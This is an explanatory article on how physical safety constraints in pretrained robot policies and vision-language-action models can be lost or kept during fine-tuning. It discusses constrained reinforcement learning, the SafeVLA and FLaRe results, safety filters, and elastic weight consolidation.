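# Preserving physical safety constraints when adapting pretrained robot policies to new tasks

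## Pretrained robot policies, adaptation, and where a safety constraint is held

In robot learning, neural networks control machines. Developers usually train a pretrained network further for a new task, robot body or building. Before this extra training, the robot may have kept to certain physical limits by not hitting the furniture, not pressing harder than a set force and not bending a joint past a set angle. It can learn the new task well and still stop keeping to these limits. Whether it does depends largely on what made it keep to them before.

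### Pretrained policies and why developers adapt them

A policy is a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A pretrained robot policy is a neural network that has already learned such a rule in simulation or from recorded data. A small example is the controller of a four-legged walking robot, which reads joint angles and returns motor targets many times a second. The large ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires camera images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes programs that only choose from a set of ready-made skills.

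Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) are built on vision-language models, which learn from images and text on the web. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the common design. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred numerical tokens. A language backbone, with 2 to 7 billion parameters in open models, combines these with the instruction, and an output module produces a short run of future actions, called an "action chunk". Training on robot recordings teaches the parts to work together; for the VLA called π0, this took roughly 10,000 hours of data from seven robot configurations. Many robots execute a whole chunk before the network processes another image. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot cannot see changes in the meantime. A hand moving at one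 metre per second through a half-second chunk travels 50 centimetres before the network uses a new image.

A broadly trained policy still needs to be adapted to a particular job. *Physical AI* reports a Toyota Research Institute study in which a pretrained model gave mixed results without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it matched single-task models using a third to a fifth as much task data. Kawaharazuka and colleagues therefore expect most practitioners to fine-tune a pretrained model. A change in embodiment, meaning the robot's joints, gripper, sensors and motors, can also make fine-tuning necessary. For example, replacing a two-finger gripper with a many-fingered hand changes the number of action dimensions and the possible contacts with objects, even though the arm stays the same.

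There are two usual ways to adapt a policy, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) sets out for VLAs. One is imitation. A person steers the robot through the new task, and training adjusts the network's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the actions the person took. The quantity that training minimises is

−E[ Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l) ]

where oₜ stands for the observations up to step t, l for the instruction, aₜ for the demonstrator's action and π for the policy. The other way is reinforcement learning. The robot acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and an algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. PPO, a standard choice, limits how far each update moves the policy. *FORCE* (2026) gives the common motive for adding reinforcement learning after imitation, which is that copying alone leaves performance under an "imitation ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations. Either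 method can update every weight or only a small added part, as low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does.

### Reward, cost and the limit b

The standard formal statement of a safety constraint in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. At step t the robot is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the probabilities of its next state depend only on those two. The reward rₜ measures progress on the task. A second number, the cost cₜ, records violations, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. For an episode of n steps, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the problem in this form, here with b for the limit:

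maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ b

The symbol E means the average over all episodes the policy could produce. Separating cost from reward matters because, in a single blended score, a fast, careless robot can score higher than a slow, careful one. Many algorithms solve the problem with the Lagrangian method, which multiplies cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts the result from reward.

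Because the limit b applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still collide. If b is 0.1 collisions per episode, a policy that exactly meets the limit will collide about 100 times in 1,000 episodes. The limit doesn't depend on how those collisions are distributed, so there could be one in each of 100 episodes or ten in each of 10 episodes. A light touch and a hard blow also count the same if the cost only counts contacts. The limit does guarantee that at most one episode in ten contains a collision, since each such episode adds at least 1 to the total. Nothing in the objective favours staying well under b, so if moving faster earns more reward, training tends to push the collision rate up to b.

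Discounting weakens the limit further. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses the usual discounted constraint, which multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than one per cent as much as the same collision at the start. This is an odd way to count damage in a long household task, since a late collision can do as much harm as an early one.

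Engineers who care about individual events want a different condition. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes cumulative constraints, which bound a total, and instantaneous constraints, which apply at every step. It also describes a division into soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. A probabilistic constraint might allow violations in at most one episode in 10,000, while a hard constraint allows none. At b = 0 the expected limit and the hard limit coincide, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. Testing cannot establish that the probability is zero, because even after a robot completes 1,000 independent episodes without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is about 3 in 1,000.

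Tayal and Nambi adapt Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that gives a safety condition on single states, to VLAs. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, positive in safe states and negative in a violation. The value of a state is the lowest margin that will occur along the robot's path from there, under the policy that makes this minimum as high as possible. If the value is negative, every policy eventually breaks the constraint from that state. Because the value is a minimum and not an average, safe moments along the path cannot offset a violation. For a robot with cameras, a network has to estimate this value, which introduces errors.

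### A copied habit and a trained constraint

The imitation formula above contains neither a cost nor a b. If a demonstrator steers a gripper around a glass, a policy that copies the demonstration will usually steer around the glass too. But training treats the detour like any other movement in the data and does not account for the fact that hitting the glass would have broken it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) states that VLAs that learn by imitation have no representation of the consequence of an action and no mechanism to abstain from one.

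Most VLA pretraining supplies only such habits. Tayal and Nambi write that existing VLA training pipelines optimise only for task performance, and *VLA-Stem* (2026) adds that most VLAs target static manipulation in unconstrained environments. Developers could fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of obstacle avoidance, but according to *VLA-Stem*, such data are expensive, especially for moving obstacles, and the extra training may damage the original skills. Training on new tasks may likewise erode careful behaviour.

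After training, a habit learned from careful demonstrations and a trained constraint look similar, because both are tendencies in the same weights and the network stores neither the cost function nor b. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the policy commit violations, usually in simulation, and pushes it away from the actions that led to them. Careful demonstrations contain few near misses, so they teach the policy little about how to recover from one. It seems reasonable to expect the trained constraint to generalize further beyond its training data than the habit, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

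A trained constraint is also easier to check than a habit learned from demonstrations. The constraint has a stated limit and a measured cost, so developers can measure the cost again after adaptation to see whether the constraint survived. A habit has no such measurement until somebody counts the collisions, and a developer who counts only after fine-tuning has no baseline. Successful fine-tuning can also remove a habit. If the new demonstrators hurry and brush against the shelf, a policy that imitates them accurately will brush against it too.

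### What a fine-tuning run can and cannot change

The weights are one place among several that can hold a constraint. The others stand beside the policy or between it and the motors.

| Place | What it contributes | Does fine-tuning change it directly? | What can make it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | A tendency to choose safe actions | Yes | New states, a new body, new dynamics |
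| Safety critic | A learned estimate of future cost or of the chance of a violation | Only if the run also trains the critic | A changed policy, new states, new dynamics |
| Safety filter | A check that changes or replaces a dangerous command | No, unless it has a learned part that the run trains | A wrong model of the robot, moved or slower sensors |
| Recovery policy | A controller that takes over near danger | Only if the run trains it | States from which it cannot return, a heavier load |
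| Safety-rated hardware | Emergency stops, interlocks, independent speed or force limits | No | Longer stopping distances, a new tool, a new layout |

Many safety critics estimate the cost that will follow if the robot continues with its current policy, so their estimates can go out of date when the policy changes, even in familiar states. Tayal and Nambi therefore keep training their critic alongside the VLA instead of freezing it after a warm-up. During fine-tuning, the VLA learns from task reward alone in states the critic rates as safe, and learns only to regain safety in all others. Across five navigation and manipulation environments, this cut cumulative cost by an average of 57% against the strongest published baseline. The robot then runs without the critic, so the constraint is again held in the policy's weights, where further fine-tuning could weaken it.

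A safety filter checks each proposed command at run time and allows, alters or replaces it. Many filters use barrier functions, which are conditions that keep the robot's state inside a safe region. A separate survey, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: fresh estimates of the robot's state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. Fine-tuning the policy affects none of these, but a new camera mount or a weaker motor affects them all. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask that logs record proposed and executed actions separately, because frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy. If a robot's collision count stays the same after adaptation, the filter may just be correcting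 its actions more often.

Safety-rated hardware, which engineers design to fail in a known safe way, is the furthest removed from the learning process. *Physical AI* holds that penalties in training can help a policy learn where the risks lie but cannot replace independent limits, collision detection and emergency stops. The settings of these safeguards still depend on assumptions about the robot. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a robot must keep 1.90 metres from an approaching person if it has a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared. If the reaction is 60 milliseconds slower, braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and 10 centimetres of sensing error is added, the distance rises to about 2.86 metres. A larger network can slow the reaction, and a heavier payload can weaken the braking.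 A protective stop still set to 1.90 metres would then trigger too late, even if it worked as designed.

### Five ways adaptation might lose the constraint

An informative experiment would measure safety cost before and after adaptation, in both the old and new settings, and count violations during adaptation. These measurements would help distinguish between at least five hypotheses about why a constraint is lost, because each predicts a different pattern.

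The same weights produce a policy's old and new behaviour, so updating them for a new task may disturb the ones that careful movement depended on. This general effect is called catastrophic forgetting. If forgetting causes the safety violations, the adapted policy should violate its limits even in its old task and setting, where only the weights have changed, and methods that penalise changes to important weights, such as elastic weight consolidation, should help. *Physical AI* cautions that such a penalty does not guarantee how the robot will behave once it acts and responds to the results.

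Developers may train a policy with a cost limit and then drop the cost term when they fine-tune it on reward or demonstrations alone. Violations can then increase even without accidental forgetting, because a shorter path close to an obstacle now earns more reward and no penalty. To test for this, developers can compare two fine-tuning runs that differ only in whether they keep the cost term. If violations rise only in the run without it, the omission is the cause. If they rise in both, developers need to investigate other causes.

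Adaptation may lead to safety violations by taking the robot into new states. Zhou and colleagues note that updates can change which states a system visits and alter its estimates of hazard. A robot that has learned to be careful near table edges may never have encountered a high shelf. Small errors make this worse because each one takes the robot further from the situations in its training data. Ross and Bagnell showed that if an imitation policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, its excess cost over T steps can grow as T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the worst case. If new states are the cause, violations should cluster in states that the earlier training did not cover, and a safety critic should be least accurate there.

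**Changed dynamics or a changed body.** *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes expected cost as J(π, f), a function of the policy π and of the dynamics f that turn actions into movement. A policy can therefore meet its limit under one f and break it under another, even if its weights stay the same. Yang and colleagues list friction, payload, calibration, network delay and actuator wear among the things that alter a fixed policy's behaviour. The effect of such changes is, in principle, easy to check by running the unadapted policy in the new setting (zero-shot transfer) and counting violations, which fine-tuning cannot have caused.

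The most familiar case is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulator's physics and sensors and those of the real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to many sources. Simulators treat bending links as rigid, simplify contact and friction, and rarely model the battery, whose falling voltage reduces the torque a motor can deliver. A policy may score well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and transferring it can endanger the robot and people nearby. The review distinguishes this reality gap from the performance gap, the difference in one policy's return between simulation and reality. The same difference can be calculated for safety cost, and it may not match the difference in return. For example, a robot may insert a plug equally often in simulation and reality but press twice as hard in reality. *Physical AI* adds that "zero-shot"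 claims need care, since developers may have used real data to tune the simulator or to choose among versions of the policy.

**Unsafe exploration.** Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and some trials will break the safety limits. A policy that ends up safe may therefore have caused damage during training. The final policy's average cost doesn't include that damage, so *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Developers can explore in a simulator instead, which protects the hardware but reintroduces the sim-to-real gap. For adaptation on the real machine, Zhou and colleagues recommend also counting rejected trials, resets and recoveries, because these add physical risk too. Risk also accumulates over repeated adaptation. If each of 20 rounds carries at most a 1% chance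 of a violation, the chance of at least one violation can be as high as 20%.

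## SafeVLA: constrained reinforcement learning on a household robot model in simulation

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained policy for a simulated household robot using constrained reinforcement learning. They compared it with a policy that started from the same weights but learned from task success alone, which comes close to a direct test of fine-tuning with and without a cost term. They also tested the starting policy, so their figures show how each kind of fine-tuning changed the number of safety violations.

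### The starting policy and the five hazards

SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a policy that Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained to imitate a program that takes the shortest path to its goal through simulated houses. In unfamiliar houses, SPOC also explored, went around obstacles and backtracked, even when it had been trained only on shortest paths. It tended to avoid furniture, although its training included no cost term for doing so.

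SPOC controls a Stretch, a wheeled robot with a light arm. At each step it receives two camera images and a written instruction, then picks one of 20 actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or moving the arm 2 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues class it as a VLA, although its core has only six transformer layers and is far smaller than VLAs with billions of parameters. SPOC has several versions with different image encoders and training data. Both fine-tuned policies start from SPOC-DINOv2, so it is the right baseline for measuring the effects of fine-tuning.

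Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Safety-CHORES for training and testing, with three tasks. In Safety-ObjNav, the robot searches several rooms for an object. In Safety-PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and picks up an object. In Safety-Fetch, it has to find an object and pick it up. An episode ends after at most 600 steps. The tests used 200, 171 and 172 scenes respectively, in houses not used for training.

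A safety predicate is a yes-or-no test for unsafe behaviour, and the benchmark has one for each of five hazards:

- **Corners.** The robot collides in a spot where little of the surrounding floor is reachable.
- **Blind spots.** It hits an object that its cameras saw earlier but no longer see.
- **Fragile collections.** While handling one object, it disturbs others packed closely around it.
- **Critical points.** It upsets something unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table. To find such objects, the simulator gives each one a tiny push, notes which of them shift, and then restores the scene.
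- **Dangerous equipment.** It touches an item on a prohibited list, which includes saws and gas canisters.

Each violation adds 1 to the cost. When a predicate depends only on the current state and action, the cost falls on the step where the violation happens. Other predicates depend on a sequence of events, and Zhang and colleagues put the whole cost on the last step. If the robot bumps a table and a knife slides off some steps later, the learning algorithm has to attribute the cost to the earlier bump. They leave better methods for this to future work. The cost also ignores severity, so hitting a chair in a corner counts as much as touching a gas canister.

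Constrained reinforcement learning can learn only from violations that occur during training, so the training scenes deliberately include hazards. Zhang and colleagues drew on 150,000 computer-generated interiors and a library of 800,000 objects, and looked for layouts with narrow corners, crowded shelves and badly balanced objects. Tayal and Nambi report that their method also depends on what happens in training. Its safety critic can learn where danger begins only in places the policy visits, so it learns little about very rare hazards.

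### How the multiplier weighs cost against reward

The limit on expected cost turns into a trainable objective through the Lagrangian method. With the limits written out, the objective is

min over θ, max over λᵢ ≥ 0, of −J_r(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ (J_cᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, J_r for its expected total reward, J_cᵢ for its expected total cost under constraint i, and bᵢ for the limit on that cost. Each λᵢ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. If a policy exceeds a limit, the bracket is positive and the maximisation over λ can make the penalty arbitrarily large. If the policy is within every limit, the best choice of λ is zero and the penalty disappears. The minimisation over θ therefore selects the policy with the most reward among those within the limits.

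In practice λ moves gradually. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy with PPO and adjusting the multiplier by the rule

λ_new = λ_old + α (J_c − b)

with λ never allowed below zero. Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 and set the step size α to 0.035. Suppose the robot's average cost is 11.6 per episode and the limit is a fifth of that, 2.32. The gap is 9.28, so the new multiplier is 0.001 + 0.035 × 9.28 = 0.3258. Before the update, a violation cost the policy almost nothing. Now it cancels about a third of a unit of reward, and if the cost stays at 11.6, the next update raises λ to 0.6506. Once the cost drops below the limit, λ starts to fall. For stability, the algorithm also divides each policy step by 1 + λ, which at λ = 0.3258 gives reward about 75% of the weight and cost about 25%.

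Implementations vary. In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) apply the method to simulated driving and pass the gap through the Adam optimiser. Adam rescales each step, so the first change in the multiplier λ would be about 0.035 regardless of the gap's size. They also point out that λ changes only after episodes end, so it cannot react to an imminent collision. A separate network that predicts future cost has to link a collision to the moments before it.

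The multiplier is used only during training, and afterward the robot runs on its weights alone. *VLSA* (2025), which proposes a run-time safety layer, argues that methods like SafeVLA treat safety as a soft objective and have no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot moves. Tayal and Nambi add that the multiplier can oscillate during training and that results depend on its settings. Later work keeps the constrained formulation but changes the source of the cost. In *SafeDojo* (2026), for example, a video world model predicts the cost.

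### Fine-tuning with and without the cost term

The comparison policy is FLaRe, which Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) made by fine-tuning SPOC with PPO on a reward given only when the robot completes its instruction. To preserve what SPOC could already do, they took precautions such as lowering the learning rate and removing a standard bonus for random exploration, because the bonus made the policy unlearn its pretraining. When they dropped any one of four such precautions, success on the fetch task fell to zero. Developers would notice that collapse at once, but they could easily miss a loss of careful movement, because a reward for success doesn't measure it.

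Zhang and colleagues trained their own FLaRe baseline for at least as many steps as SafeVLA. They also trained a variant with a fixed penalty for each violation. The table gives success rates and average cumulative cost per episode.

| Policy | ObjNav success | ObjNav cost | PickUp success | PickUp cost | Fetch success | Fetch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC-DINOv2 (starting policy) | 0.43 | 13.50 | 0.86 | 10.29 | 0.14 | 13.97 |
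| FLaRe (success only) | 0.822 | 12.36 | 0.912 | 7.08 | 0.605 | 43.36 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 0.75 | 4.76 | 0.918 | 7.50 | 0.45 | 18.19 |
| SafeVLA | 0.865 | 1.85 | 0.928 | 0.37 | 0.637 | 8.08 |

SafeVLA has the lowest cost on every task, and its success is no worse than FLaRe's. Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% reduction in cost relative to FLaRe, calculated from the sum of the three tasks' costs, which is 62.796 for FLaRe and 10.310 for SafeVLA. Fetch dominates this figure because it accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total. The reductions for individual tasks are 85% for ObjNav, 95% for PickUp and 81% for Fetch.

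The size of SafeVLA's cost reduction also depends on the baseline. On Fetch, the reduction is only 42% against SPOC-DINOv2. It is larger against the model trained only for success, because that training had raised the cost so much. The paper gives SafeVLA's cost on Fetch as 8.084 in one table and 8.984 in another. The higher number would make the overall reduction 82.1%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is correct.

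The gain in success is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 3.85%, but in absolute terms the success rates on the three tasks rise by an average of three percentage points. With about 200 test episodes per task, differences of that size can easily arise by chance. It is safer to conclude that adding the constraint did not reduce success.

A success in the table can still include collisions. Tayal and Nambi retested SafeVLA on the navigation and fetch tasks and counted only episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation. Its success rate by this measure was 0.59 on navigation and 0.34 on fetch. If its overall success in their runs matched the published rates, about a third of its successful navigation episodes and nearly half of its successful fetches contained at least one violation. The method keeps average cost near a limit. Most of the remaining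 cost on Fetch comes from the robot's own collisions, which account for 7.93 of the 8.08 in an earlier version of the paper that separates them from damage to objects.

### Did training for success make the robot less safe?

From SPOC-DINOv2 to FLaRe, success on Fetch rises from 0.14 to 0.605, but cost more than triples, from 13.97 to 43.36. On the other two tasks cost falls, by 9% on ObjNav and 31% on PickUp. Training for success alone therefore doesn't always make a robot less safe, and better skill may even prevent some collisions. Cost falls most on PickUp, which SPOC could already do well, and rises on Fetch, where SPOC rarely succeeded. Perhaps fine-tuning disturbs careful movement more when the policy has more to learn, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

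The increase in cost on Fetch came from collisions involving the robot's own body or arm, which rose from 10.68 to 41.41 per episode. Disturbance to objects fell from 3.29 to 1.96. FLaRe reached for objects more successfully and knocked over fewer of the others.

Part of the rise could reflect longer episodes, since cost accumulates with each step and a robot that gives up early has little time to hit anything. Zhang and colleagues report cost per episode, so we can't tell from the table. Hu and colleagues give an average length of 258 steps for FLaRe's fetch episodes. If FLaRe's episodes were about that long in the Safety-CHORES tests too, SPOC's would have had to average only 83 steps for the two policies to have the same cost per step. If SPOC wandered until the 600-step cutoff, FLaRe's cost per step was about seven times as high as SPOC's.

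Two other results suggest that episode length is not the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned FLaRe further with a small penalty for each step, to make it quicker. Its fetch episodes became 14% shorter, but it still averaged 10.0 collisions per episode, so collisions per step rose by about 16%. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success across FLaRe's episodes, meaning that failed episodes tended to have higher costs. SPOC failed far more often than FLaRe on Fetch but still had a lower cost, so its failures must have been of a different kind, in which it moved less, stopped sooner or hit fewer things.

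In episodes where no policy can complete the task, differences in success don't affect the comparison. FLaRe's average cost in these episodes was 71.68, compared with 14.63 for SPOC and 2.20 for SafeVLA. Episodes last at most 600 steps, so FLaRe incurred on average at least one unit of cost about every eight steps. The *SafeVLA* project page describes one such episode, in which a baseline robot looking for a rolling pin gets trapped in a narrow hallway and keeps hitting the furniture. A reward for success gives a robot no reason to stop trying, so training only for success may have made FLaRe more persistent, which increases cost when the robot is stuck.

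Zhang and colleagues do not say which version of SPOC they used in this test, and the versions differ a great deal. On Fetch, SPOC-SigLip-S, which has a different image encoder, had a cost of 32.41, more than twice that of SPOC-DINOv2. Taking it as the baseline would turn the tripling into a rise of a third. SafeVLA's low cost is also partly explained by the fact that it often stops moving after a short search. Stopping may well be right, but a policy that never moved would score even better. Tetteh and Fleming found this problem on a simulated race track, where no policy finished the route and lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled. SafeVLA's high success rules out this explanation in the ordinary tests. When every task is impossible, success can't serve as a check, and distance or active time would have to replace it.

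The threefold rise has also not clearly appeared elsewhere. Tayal and Nambi fine-tuned the same kind of policy without a safety mechanism and measured a fetch cost of 14.1, close to SPOC's and far below FLaRe's. They do not present this policy as a copy of FLaRe, and its training may have differed, but the result shows that fine-tuning only for success can leave the cost roughly unchanged. The missing cost term is the most likely reason that FLaRe's own cost stayed so high, judging by the comparison with SafeVLA, which started from the same weights and used the same main PPO settings.

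### Fixed penalties and tighter limits

Reward shaping is a simpler way to discourage collisions. Here it subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, which amounts to freezing λ in the Lagrangian method. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty to 1. On PickUp, the cost still ended slightly above FLaRe's. On Fetch, the 
cost fell by 58%, but success also fell, from 0.605 to 0.45. The same penalty was thus too low for PickUp and apparently too high for Fetch. An adjustable multiplier would have kept rising on PickUp until the cost met the limit.

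Hu and colleagues got better results with a fixed penalty. They took FLaRe after its main training and subtracted 0.5 for every collision. In six hours of further training, collisions on the fetch task dropped from 10.0 to 3.1 per episode, while success barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.7%. Their penalty was half as large, and they added it to a policy that could already do the task. Either difference might explain the better result. Fixed penalties can evidently work, but developers have to find the right value for each task and can't tell from the penalty how many collisions will remain after training.

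With the Lagrangian method, developers set a limit on violations and the algorithm finds how heavily to penalize them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ObjNav with limits of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's safety cost, or about 1.24, 2.47 and 6.18. The resulting policies had costs of 1.16, 1.85 and 5.91, all within their limits, and success rates of 0.822, 0.865 and 0.868. Tightening the limit from 50% to 20% lowered the success rate by only 0.003. The policy with the strictest limit matched FLaRe's success rate with less than a tenth of its safety cost.

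SafeVLA sets its cost limits at 20% of FLaRe's cost. This is convenient, but it bases the limits on the behaviour of an unsafe policy rather than on how much damage a household would accept. On Fetch, the limit is about 8.67. SafeVLA meets it if its cost is 8.084 and slightly exceeds it if the paper's other figure, 8.984, is correct.

A multiplier that applies everywhere may also be a poor way to use a safety signal. Tayal and Nambi tested this on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, keeping the same safety critic and changing only its role in training. When a multiplier weighed the critic's estimate against reward, violation-free success was 0.33 and cost was 7.80. Their own method, which keeps reward and safety apart, raised violation-free success to 0.54 and lowered cost to 6.90. The multiplier therefore accounts for part of SafeVLA's remaining problems, at least on that robot.

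### Changed appearance and physical robots

Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeVLA in houses with altered lighting, wall and floor colours, and object materials, first separately and then all together. The model's weights and the simulated physics stayed fixed, so any change in behaviour had to come from the images. The project page reports that the visual changes had minimal impact on safety.

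Tayal and Nambi got less favourable results when they ran their own version of these tests on SafeVLA. With new colours, its safety cost rose from 1.82 to 3.42 on the navigation task and from 8.98 to 15.1 on the fetch task. The new navigation cost is above the limit of about 2.47 that Zhang and colleagues used in training. New lighting had less effect. Tayal and Nambi have an interest in showing that their own method does better, but their figures for unaltered houses closely match the published ones, which suggests the test was fair. Success rates changed little, falling from 0.59 to 0.54 on navigation, so a developer who checked only task success after a colour change would miss most of the effect.

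Tayal and Nambi's own policy kept its cost low under the same alterations. They attribute this to their critic, which they say gives more cautious estimates when images look unfamiliar and so steers the policy towards recovery earlier. That explanation is doubtful because the robot runs without the critic after training.

There is even less evidence from physical robots. Zhang and colleagues list their reliance on simulation for both training and evaluation as a primary limitation, and say extensive validation on physical robots is a necessary next step. They report no violation rate from a physical robot, so it is unknown whether the constraint would hold outside the simulator. In an earlier version of their paper, they add that real robots will also need external protection, such as physical barriers or filters. Hu and colleagues ran FLaRe on a real Stretch in an apartment, where it completed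 67% of fetch tasks, compared with 33% for SPOC. They report success but not collisions for the real robot, so it is unknown whether the rise in fetch cost seen in simulation also occurs there.

### Would the safety gain survive another fine-tune?

Zhang and colleagues describe SafeVLA's learned constraints as "deeply ingrained" and largely independent of task success, based on tests that changed the task or the scenery but kept the policy's weights fixed. These tests don't show whether the constraints would survive if a developer fine-tuned SafeVLA for a new chore with a reward for success and no cost term. The independence from success is also only approximate. SafeVLA's cost still has a correlation of −0.18 with success, which is not significant at their 1% threshold but would be at the more common 5% threshold.

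There are better reasons to expect some of the gain to last. On ObjNav, a policy with a cost of 5.91 had a success rate of 0.868, against 0.865 for one with a cost of 1.85. FLaRe had a higher cost than both and succeeded less often. Collisions seem to bring little advantage on that task, so a reward for success would do little to encourage them in SafeVLA. PPO also keeps each update small, so a short run on a similar task might change the policy little.

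But once λ is gone, nothing corrects the policy when it drifts. In Hu and colleagues' penalty experiment, six hours of training cut collisions by more than two thirds while the success rate changed by less than a percentage point. Policies with very different collision rates can therefore be almost equally successful, and a reward for success can't distinguish between them, so a large rise in collisions could also go unnoticed. Their step penalty is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, since many developers will want a faster robot, and it increased collisions per step. If FLaRe's result on Fetch is a guide, a demanding new task could make the policy even less safe.

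None of these experiments measures SafeVLA's safety cost after further fine-tuning. Developers could easily test this with the existing benchmark by fine-tuning the SafeVLA ObjNav policy on Fetch, once with the cost term and once without, and then running both versions in the original navigation houses. They should report cost per step as well as cost per episode, because a robot that stops early can have a low cost per episode without acting more safely. Without this test, the evidence for SafeVLA's low cost covers only the weights that Zhang and colleagues tested.

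## Simulated robots that change task or lose a leg: is the constraint remembered?

The SafeVLA experiments leave open whether a trained constraint lasts after training moves on to something else. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on much smaller simulated robots. The safety constraint stays fixed while the robot's task or body changes several times, and the robot later returns to tasks and bodies it has already trained on.

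### Two runners and an arm

HalfCheetah is a standard simulated robot with a front leg, a back leg and six motorised joints. It earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost of 1 at every step on which it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. After every million training steps, Coursey and colleagues remove a leg or put the missing one back. The run has eight stages, four with the intact body, two without the front leg and two without the back leg. Their second benchmark does the same with Ant, a four-legged robot that loses both front or both back legs and has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second.

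Both benchmarks build on *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. According to its *Safe Velocity* page, the speed limit is half the top speed a robot reaches after a million steps of ordinary PPO training. The limit therefore conflicts with the reward for running fast, and a robot that runs badly will rarely break it.

Removing a leg is a deliberately drastic change. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) found in a forerunner to this work, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, that a single policy could handle every version of the robot when they changed only mass or friction. Many real adaptations are similarly mild, so the benchmarks may overstate how much an ordinary fine-tuning run would erase.

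In the third benchmark, a robot arm learns to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer, training for 2 million steps on each task, and then goes through all three again. A coffee mug stands between the gripper and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies flat. The episode continues after the mug falls, so if the arm knocks it over at step 100 of 500 and never rights it, the episode's total cost is about 36,000.

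### Constrained policy optimization and elastic weight consolidation

One of the methods they compare is constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017). Before each update, CPO runs the current policy and uses the recorded steps to estimate how a small change in the weights would alter reward and cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, it makes an update aimed only at lowering cost. The Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over between updates, whereas CPO recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost each time. This keeps the policy's cost near the limit throughout training, but the theory assumes that the environment stays the same.

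Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) deals with forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed it on image recognition and Atari games, and other researchers have used it on a real robot arm. When training on an old task ends, the algorithm saves the weights θ\* and estimates how important each one was. For weight i, the importance is

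Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ (∂ log π(aₙ | sₙ) / ∂θᵢ)²

The sum runs over N recorded steps of the old task. The derivative gives how strongly the log-probability of the recorded action would change if weight i moved slightly. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling. Statisticians know these numbers as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. During training on the new task, the algorithm minimises

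L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new task and λ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the added term to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights. When they gave every weight the same stiffness, the network could no longer learn the new task properly.

In a small example, a policy has two weights, both 0 after the old task, and two recorded steps. The derivatives are 1.2 and −0.6 for the first weight and 0.4 and −0.2 for the second, so the importances are F₁ = (1.44 + 0.36)/2 = 0.9 and F₂ = (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.1. The new task's loss is ½(θ₁ − 2)² + ½(θ₂ − 2)², which is lowest when both weights are 2. With λ = 10, the total loss is lowest at θᵢ = 2/(1 + 10Fᵢ), which gives 0.2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The important weight moves only a tenth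 of the way to 2, while the other moves halfway. But if the new task's loss were ten times as steep, the important weight would also move about halfway, to 1.05.

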